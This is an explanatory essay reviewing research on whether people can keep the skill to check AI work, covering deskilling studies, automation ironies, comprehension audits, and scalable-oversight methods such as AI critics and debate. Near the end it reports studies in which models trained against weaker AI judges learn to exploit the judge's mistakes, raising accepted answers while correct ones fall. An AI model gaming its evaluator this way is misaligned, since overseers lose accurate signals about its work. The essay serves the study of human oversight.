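Those who used AI to understand the library scored about as well as the programmers without AI, or better, and those who asked only about concepts weren't slow. But the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that anyone can keep learning by asking for explanations. People who are curious about how code works may ask more questions and also learn more with or without an AI. Random assignment supports the overall gap between 50% and 67%, but not the differences within the table.

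The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would last or would close once the programmers had used Trio for a month. The study may also understate the effect of current tools, because its assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, answered questions in a sidebar. Anthropic expects coding agents that do the work themselves to affect learning more. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, but a study without such checks could easily underestimate the effect.

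### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group could use GPT Base, which gave answers much as ordinary ChatGPT does. Another had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*). The remaining students had only their textbooks and other traditional resources.

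PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that, during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam that everyone took without help, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same.

The tutor prevented the harm, but its very large advantage in practice disappeared in the exam. Anyone judging the students by their practice work would have concluded that both AI groups were learning faster than the rest. A manager who judges junior staff by the work they produce with AI could make the same mistake.

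*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults who already knew the material. In one experiment, 585 people worked on 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then on three more after the researchers removed the AI without warning. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. In an earlier version the gap was wider, at 57% and 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems. Weak participants could meet that threshold with the AI's help, so more of them probably remained in the AI group.

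This can't be skill loss in the usual sense, because people don't forget school arithmetic in 15 minutes. Unlike many of those with AI, the people without it had just practised on 11 problems. Some of those who had used AI also seemed less willing to try. In the earlier version, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, although skipping carried no advantage. The difference was smaller in the later experiment and could have been chance.

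As with the programmers, results varied with how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. An AI they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so this group must have contained a larger share of able or determined participants, even though the groups had scored similarly on an easy test at the start. Such differences between participants probably also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

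*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), another frequently cited study, measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Electrical signals from different parts of the head were least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as initial evidence that the "cognitive cost may be measurable". However, weaker coordination during a task may only mean that the task took less effort. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator presumably does less mental work than someone who does it on paper, but she hasn't necessarily forgotten how to add. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would have to test people after they stopped using the AI. Only 18 participants returned for a session in which they swapped conditions, and only nine of them moved from ChatGPT to writing unaided.

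### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that people can learn from a stronger machine comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. It used a strong program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

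The quality of players' moves had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than new moves had been in the past. Players may have memorised some of the openings the programs often used, but good players have always memorised openings from stronger players.

This is also a before-and-after comparison, with no group of professionals who went without AI. It is more convincing than the one in Poland because it covers more than six decades before the change, rather than three months. Something other than AI could still have caused the change, but it would have had to transform professional Go at just that time.

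Unlike many workers, Go players study with AI and then have to play without it, so the machine can't do their job for them. They learn the result within hours, and their income depends on their own skill. The bookkeeper's employer pays her for correct accounts and has no reason to care who finds the errors. She is more like the students who used GPT Base, although she doesn't take an exam.

### Doing the work and checking it

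Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task without AI, which isn't quite what an overseer needs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, and error detection, in which a person recognises that the AI's output is wrong. Someone who can't do a task can't take it over, but may still be able to check it. Many people can spot a mistake in a French letter that they couldn't have written. Conversely, a programmer who writes excellent code may be careless when reading other people's.

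The mathematics experiments and the study of Go therefore provide little direct evidence about error detection. In colonoscopy, doing the task and checking the AI overlap much more. If the AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor has to find it as she would without AI, so a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas unaided has probably become worse at catching the AI's misses. But she also has to recognise when the AI has marked healthy tissue by mistake, which none of the detection rates measure.

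Recognising failed instruments, which the pilots found difficult, is closer to the skill of checking. The programmers' quiz is also closer to it, because Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with oversight of AI-written code in mind and left out code writing. The large gap in debugging is therefore worrying, though someone answering a debugging question usually knows that there is an error to find. A reviewer of real AI output doesn't know whether there is one, and most of what she reads is correct.

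None of these studies tested whether people who have relied on AI for longer catch fewer errors in AI-written work. An employer that already plants errors in the work its staff review could find out by randomly assigning some new staff to work without AI for their first year, then comparing how many planted errors they and the other new staff catch as reviewers.

Until someone does this, the evidence that weaker skill means weaker checking is indirect, such as the earlier finding by Dissanayake and colleagues that advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners did. People might also get better at checking AI through practice alone. That experiment found no sign of this, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

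## The argument that people will become unable to check AI

Even without direct evidence, many people expect that relying on AI will make people worse at finding its errors, because this seems to follow from four premises:

- Checking an AI's work takes skill at that kind of work.
- People keep a skill only by practising it.
- People who delegate work to an AI practise less.
- A more capable AI produces work that takes more skill to check.

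If all four are true, people's competence will fall further and further behind what oversight requires. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI instead of writing her own. She might still correct a badly worded clause but no longer notice when a clause her client needs is missing.

### Bainbridge's two arguments

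The worry long predates today's AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plant operators who once controlled a process by hand and now watch a computer do it. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may gradually become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal operation.

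The first people to monitor these plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would lack. She also thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge also argued that even operators who have lost none of their skill face "an impossible task" when they check a computer's decisions. Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer takes more into account than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

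People can therefore become unable to check an AI because their skill declines, or because it stays the same while the skill they need rises. The World Economic Forum article reports scores on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, that illustrate the widening gap. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of the questions correctly. A system based on GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the best model scored about 94%. In 2023, an expert who disagreed with the AI was more likely than it was to be right, but now she is much less likely to be. Practice can restore a lost skill, but it may not help people whom the AI overtook while they were still practising regularly.

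### How a loss of skill could feed on itself

Lost skill could make checking less worthwhile, and less checking would then cost people more skill. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose an accountant loses 20% of her skill each year and regains 20% multiplied by h, the share of her firm's tax returns that she prepares or checks by hand. If her skill is S this year, next year it will be

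0.8 × S + 0.2 × h

While she handles every return, h is 1, the loss and the gain cancel, and her skill stays at 1. Then the firm has an AI prepare the returns, and she has time to check only one in five, so her skill falls towards 0.2. Suppose the share of errors she catches falls in proportion to her skill, 3% of the AI's returns are wrong, and each uncaught error costs $2,000.

| Years since the change | Skill | Errors caught | Average saving per check |
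|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% | $36 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 50% | $30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 43% | $26 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 37% | $22 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 32% | $19 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 28% | $17 |

If a check costs $20, it no longer pays for itself after four years. The accountant's decline has pushed the break-even error rate above 3%, even though the AI hasn't improved. If the firm stops checking at that point, she gets no more practice, and five years later her skill is about 0.17.

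Real skill may decline much more slowly, and the colonoscopy studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose any. The accountant might also keep catching obvious errors long after she has forgotten the finer points, so her detection rate may not fall in proportion to her skill. But the feedback doesn't depend on the exact figures. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) argues that the long-run risk comes from the combination of reliance that follows current performance and skill that depends on use, rather than from AI assistance itself.

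The firm in this example is short-sighted because it counts the errors that a check catches but not the skill that checking preserves. Foresight might not solve the problem, though. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. The organisation knows how skill declines, bears the full cost of every missed error and chooses how much practice to pay for. The table compares the results for a weaker checker and a much better one, each after a long time without an outage. The last row instead averages over periods with and without an outage.

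| | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods into the failure | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the better checker, human skill adds so little on an ordinary day that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. This is the right choice by the organisation's own standards, because it misses fewer errors overall. But it has kept too little skill if errors are more common when the checker fails, for example because one software change both disables the checker and introduces errors. The percentages come from a simulation, and Gan and Gan say that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism.

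Mitchell and colleagues suggest that weaker oversight could also change the AI itself. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training could produce more such summaries. Later reviewers would then find it harder to notice problems.

### Where the next reviewers come from

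Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple work under supervision, and AI tends to take over the simple work first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, the rate at which expertise S grows is

δ × E^γ × P^(1 − γ) − d × S

where E is time in education, P is time in practice, δ measures how fast people learn and d how fast expertise fades. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much education matters compared with practice. If they matter equally (γ = 0.5), cutting practice by 75% eventually halves the stock of expertise. Doubling the time in education would bring it back only to about 71% of its original level.

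Firms might still have good reasons to train people. Garicano and Rayo observe in *Training in the Age of AI* that juniors usually can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they pay by doing menial work for less than it is worth. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI does this menial work almost for free, so beginners have less to offer, but it also makes advanced juniors more productive, which gives firms more reason to train them.

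Garicano and Rayo consider the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior lawyer gives the firm everything she produces during training, but can leave at any time and earn what her skills are then worth. To keep her, the firm has to hold back some knowledge until the end. If she discounts future income at 20% a year, then two years before she finishes, her output can't exceed 67% of a trained lawyer's, or she would do better to leave. Longer training gives the firm more years of her work, but she has to start out knowing less. The most profitable length is five years, with the junior starting at 1/e, or 37%, of a trained lawyer's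 output. AI that can replace only people below that level replaces none of the work that made her worth training.

| Trained lawyer's output per year | Output needed to outperform the AI | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $60,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 2 years | $405,000 |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3 | 5 years | $1,104,000 |

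In the second row, the AI has become better at junior work and the firm gains about a quarter less, so it may decide that training isn't worthwhile. In the third, the AI has also doubled what a trained lawyer can produce, and training is more attractive than before. Whether AI destroys apprenticeships therefore depends on which effect grows faster, which could differ between professions.

But profitable training doesn't guarantee competent reviewers, because someone still has to bring beginners to the point where they are more useful than the AI. Rayo suggests that universities could do this by teaching general principles. Firms could also ask graduates to accept lower pay in return for training, or governments could subsidise it, though this would be expensive for graduates or taxpayers.

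Juniors may also learn less even if they keep their jobs. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which novices learn what their mentors know. If automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, some novices get worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves. If it instead saves the best experts enough time to take on more novices, knowledge spreads faster. Ide reports that early studies find junior workers have done relatively badly in occupations more exposed to AI, but these studies don't show who trains those workers afterwards.

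Computing enrolment is also falling in the United States. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science at four-year colleges fell by 12.4% in autumn 2026, while engineering and health each grew by more than 6%. Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate computer science programmes lost 18.4% of their students over two years and graduate programmes lost 27.1%.

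Rembert connects the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. This is plausible, since 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, but fewer foreign students were also coming to the US. *More students are going to college* (KIOS, 2026) reports that when enrolment first fell, in 2025, a director at the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the data, cited both causes. We can't tell from the 2026 figures how much each contributed, because they are preliminary, cover 46% of institutions and contain no information on international students. The field had also grown for years beforehand, so a smaller intake may not mean a shortage. Any shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear.

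### Do the premises hold?

Checking doesn't always take skill at the task. A program can check a formal proof, and anyone can see whether a lamp that an AI has repaired lights up. People who have an easy, independent test can lose the skill and still check the work. The premise is more plausible for work like the lawyer's, where the most serious mistake may be an omission.

The illustration assumed that the accountant learns as much from checking a return as from preparing one. If so, people lose practice only when they stop checking, and a firm that checks most of the AI's work runs little risk of this. However, Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and find out how well it worked. An accountant who prepares returns discovers her mistakes when the figures don't add up, but one who approves a long series of correct returns learns little about whether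 she would have noticed a wrong one.

Society may also need only a few people with the skill to check AI. A team of specialists could check random samples, and a sample of 2,000 outputs measures an error rate about equally well whether the AI has produced a million or a billion. But specialists who look only at samples can't stop a rare disaster in the work they don't see, and they still need somewhere to learn the skill.

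Checks by human experts might also become very expensive. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verifying a task rises with the expert's wage and with how long the true result takes to appear, and falls in proportion to the expert's experience. If experts become so scarce that their pay doubles, and those who remain are only 50% more experienced, checking costs a third more.

AI could replace some of the practice that it removes. Professional Go players improved after they began to study with stronger programs, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create realistic simulations in which people can practise at any level. This seems to be the best reply to the worry about junior staff. However, junior accountants now earn a salary while they learn because their work is worth something, and simulated tax returns can't be sold, so it remains unclear who would pay for this practice.

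People have given up many skills, such as long division on paper, without harm, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that relying on tools often saves time and mental effort. But a calculator does the same sum in the same way every time, so a few engineers can test the design and everyone else can trust it. An AI that handles open-ended requests can be right a thousand times and then wrong on a request that may look no different from the others.

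Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent requires them to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference explains why agents are hard to supervise now, but it doesn't show that they always will be. It would matter little if people forgot how to check an AI that was as dependable as a calculator at some task, but they would first need good evidence that it was. Where nobody knows the right answers in advance, collecting that evidence requires knowing how to check the AI's work.

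### Keeping people in practice

Some regulators already require skilled workers to keep practising. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

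The evidence that practice works is fairly good but mostly observational. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice predicted accuracy in a manual approach better than total flying experience did. However, keen pilots may both practise more and fly better. A policy of encouraging practice may also not lead to much of it. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

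Ordinary practice gives up the time that the AI saves. In the illustration, the accountant's skill eventually settles at the share of returns she handles herself, so keeping it at 0.6 would mean preparing or checking 60% of them by hand. Well-designed exercises should take less time. If an hour of exercises preserved as much skill as three hours of ordinary work, she would need only a third of the time. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But Bainbridge warned that people can't simulate faults they haven't foreseen, and advised teaching operators general strategies for working out what is wrong.

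An organisation can't safely wait for the AI to fail and then retrain its staff. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after a failure. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.73 just before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above until then, they would have to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37.

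A permanent reserve of skill needn't be ruinously expensive, though. In the simulation with the better checker, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15% to the organisation's costs. Staff could also flag work more readily during a failure. If they wrongly flagged 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 21.5%. This would make sense for the wholesaler's bookkeeper during a week without her AI, since a needless query to a supplier costs much less than paying a forged invoice.

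Employers would need to test people without AI to know whether any of this was working. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 correct ones could show that a team was far below the level it needed. It couldn't reliably detect a decline over a single period, so an employer would have to use more cases or compare results over a longer time.

Mitchell and colleagues would build more of the practice into everyday work with AI. They recommend deliberate friction, meaning steps that make a person think before accepting the AI's proposal. She might have to record her own decision before seeing the AI's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Employers could also rotate staff between doing the same task with and without AI, and use planted errors to decide who needs a break or retraining. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work should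 also aim to develop people's skills, perhaps by giving a junior employee a task that the AI could have done.

For the bookkeeper, friction might mean judging every tenth invoice herself before she sees the AI's answer. This would slow the firm somewhat, but she would practise on real invoices and find out immediately where she and the AI disagreed.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike these measures. Monitoring how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. Some of the measures have reduced overreliance in earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them all together. It is also much easier to show that a measure makes people less credulous in one session than to show that it preserves their skill for ten years.

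### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more formal check for companies that use AI to do AI research. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of work must show that they understand it, however much of it an AI did. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it before telling the team. They then give the team an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes, with short enough notice to make cramming difficult. The team may use AI tools to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or answer the questions.

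The auditors require different levels of understanding for different subjects.

| Level | What the team has to understand |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the industry in general understands them |

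For each important question, at least one member of the team must have an adequate answer. In a fictional example, a team has built software that tries out different ways of training a model and automatically passes the best version on to colleagues. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, the team discovers that the software instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore have been chosen as the best, and nobody knows whether one was. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

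After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated or critical failures, the company can suspend a unit's authority to release anything and withdraw what the unit has already released. The auditors don't fail people who understand what they did, even if their scientific judgment was poor. In another fictional example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because she can explain it and recognises its weakness when the auditor questions her.

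A small number of audits could reveal widespread ignorance. If teams would fail audits on 25% of contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 50 hours per audit. That is a modest amount of time for a large AI company, but nobody has run such a pilot. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might hesitate to fail it.

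Their case for acting now relies partly on data from 224 organisations that publish AI software. They compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Among changes without detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at roughly 80%. But by the end of the period, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and on changes with detected AI use they were at 36% of that rate. For the 42 accounts that submitted the most changes, usually with automation tools, the share of changes with a human review fell from about half to below 30%.

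The typical regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code as before, so comments per line would have fallen by roughly this much even if reviewers had kept writing about as many comments, or slightly more. AI may not explain all of the fall, since comments also became rarer on changes with no detected AI use, though the researchers could detect only some AI use. Part of the fall for the busiest accounts came from new projects entering the data. Among projects active throughout, the rate was typically about 40%.

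The data measure attention, and the audits measure whether people understand particular pieces of work. Neither directly measures skill at finding errors. Someone could study an AI's program well enough to answer every question about it and still miss a flaw that neither she nor the auditor thought to look for. But a company that regularly failed its audits would have good reason to doubt its reviewers.

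### When being in practice isn't enough

Practice, rotation and friction mainly address the loss of skill, and at best they keep people as skilled as humans can be. If even experts in full practice can't follow an AI's work, these measures will show that but won't make the experts able to follow it.

Comprehension audits could help, because the company has to pause work that nobody on the team can explain, whether the team has forgotten how such things work or never could have understood them. This would stop a company from building on work it didn't understand, though it wouldn't make people more capable. At the lowest level of the examination, however, the team doesn't have to understand why a model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues have little choice about this, since no team could pass otherwise, but the audits therefore leave out the part of AI research that people already understand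 least.

Bainbridge suggested another approach. If a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods that she can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. The wholesaler could require its AI to decide every payment by written rules that the bookkeeper can apply herself. She could then check any payment, but the firm would give up whatever the AI could have achieved by using patterns too complicated to write down.

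Both approaches limit the AI's work to what humans can understand, so using them means giving up more as the AI improves. A company will find it hard to accept that loss while its competitors use work that nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues think that rules binding all the competing companies would be the best protection against this pressure.

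## Using AI to help people oversee stronger AI

An AI's operators could use other AI systems to help people judge its harder work, instead of restricting it to work that people can follow. This is a central idea in research on scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) originally described scalable oversight as a problem of limited human time. In its example, an office cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but set aside a lost phone. People in the office could settle any doubtful case, but they don't have time to answer questions about everything the robot picks up, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a small number of answers.

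The office workers know whether they have lost a phone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on cases where people don't know the answer, because the system may be better than they are at most of the skills a task requires.

### When judging is easier than producing

Most of the proposed methods assume that people, at least with help, can judge work they couldn't have produced. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper can't follow the formula that determines the amount. But if an AI points out that the formula counts 360 days in a year while the contract says 365, she can check the contract. If the AI is right, she has good reason to stop the payment, even though she still can't calculate the amount herself.

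Suppose the AI instead objects that the formula relies on an unrealistic forecast of interest rates. The bookkeeper can't look that up, and two economists might disagree about it. Dividing the question into smaller ones may only produce more questions like it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI safety research. For example, researchers trying to decide whether a new model has hidden aims may have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and misjudging this could invalidate their conclusion. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

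Bowman and colleagues came across both situations when they asked people to answer questions about a 5,000-word story in five minutes, with help from an AI assistant that had the text. Reading the story would have taken 15 to 30 minutes. Participants often asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. This worked well for questions of fact, but less well for questions such as what the story's message was, where the assistant was more likely to make things up and no single passage could settle the answer.

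The experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants have to get good answers out of the AI without expert help, and the researchers then compare their answers with the correct ones. The other task consisted of specialised exam questions.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
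| AI alone, using the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone. But the results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded one person from each group who did much better than the rest without help. Participants also sometimes accepted false claims because the AI made them sound plausible. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was at its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

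The participants had something to add partly because the assistant was bad at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Current systems are much better at both, so the same people would now have less to add just by talking to the AI. The methods below are meant to give people more help than conversation alone.

### AI critics

The simplest method is to have one AI do the work and another look for flaws in it. A person then checks each objection and decides whether to accept the work. If developers use this method for training, they reward the first AI when the person accepts its work.

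Suppose 10 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 invoices are wrong. A critic finds the fault in 9 of them and raises a mistaken objection to 50 of the correct ones. At three minutes each, she can check the 59 objections in about three hours, compared with 50 hours for all the invoices. If she judges every objection correctly, she stops nine wrong payments and delays no correct ones. If she trusts every objection, she also holds up 50 correct payments. If she starts ignoring objections because most are mistaken, she stops none of the wrong payments.

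So the person judges whether a particular objection is true. She needs to know enough to check the objection against the evidence, but less than she would need to find the problem herself. She does nothing about the tenth wrong invoice, because the critic hasn't flagged it.

Studies by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models grow therefore depends partly on whether their ability to criticise improves faster than their work becomes harder to criticise.

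*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was more accurate with the critic than when it saw only the proposer's defense of its solution. It accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

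The critic didn't help in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge verifies what it says, though they caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. If people behave similarly, employers should train reviewers to investigate a critique's claims instead of deferring to them as expert opinion.

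### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue before a judge, ideally a person. Each AI defends a different answer and replies to the other's arguments over several rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. Training rewards the AI that convinces the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method will favour the truth if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

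The person decides which side is right. She has to follow an argument, notice when one side avoids a point and resist being swayed by the more fluent speaker, but she doesn't need to know the subject.

Early experiments in 2022 found that short debates about stories didn't make judges more accurate. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but helped less reliably when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

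*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy that argued for the correct or the incorrect statement.

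| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after a debate were statistically significant, and the single adviser produced no improvement. But even after a debate, individuals were not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing. The people who read a debate started ten points behind those with an adviser and finished nine points ahead, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that final difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs is therefore better than the evidence that it leaves people more accurate than an adviser does.

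Voting seemed to help, perhaps because different people made different mistakes, but discussing the debate in small groups added nothing. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. An organisation could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts to act on, but about a quarter of the verdicts it acted on would still be wrong.

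Debate helped AI judges less consistently than human ones. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn than the human judges. Still, Carro and colleagues' results give developers little reason to assume that cheaper AI judges can replace human ones and keep the benefit.

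### What happens when an AI judge does the training

Developers have a strong incentive to make this replacement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that, even with AI assistance, human oversight will cost too much to cover every action a very powerful model takes during training, let alone in use. AI judges are cheaper and can cover far more cases, but they will typically be weaker than the model they judge. Training may then teach the model to satisfy the judge without doing the task better.

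*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how this happens with small models solving school mathematics problems. In one case, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In another, a relatively strong judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The sum is easy to check, so difficulty doesn't explain the mistake. The answer looked correct, and the judge had no reference answer to compare it with.

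Wang also found that better judges were fooled less deeply, and that the size of the gap between judge and model didn't clearly predict how soon the judge was fooled. But the judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the system they oversee.

Debate can reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because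 developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

In preliminary runs, however, the critic's objections grew longer and it began to win almost every argument, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of up to 150 words, but this also prevented the critic from explaining more complicated flaws. People wrote the rules, noticed that the critic was winning too often and worked out why, which takes some knowledge of both mathematics and how models behave in training. They did not judge individual solutions during training.

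### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two answers, and gets some of them wrong. Developers train a stronger model on these labels without trying to improve the supervisor's judgments, then test whether the model has become more accurate than its supervisor. In experiments, a small AI model usually stands in for the human supervisor.

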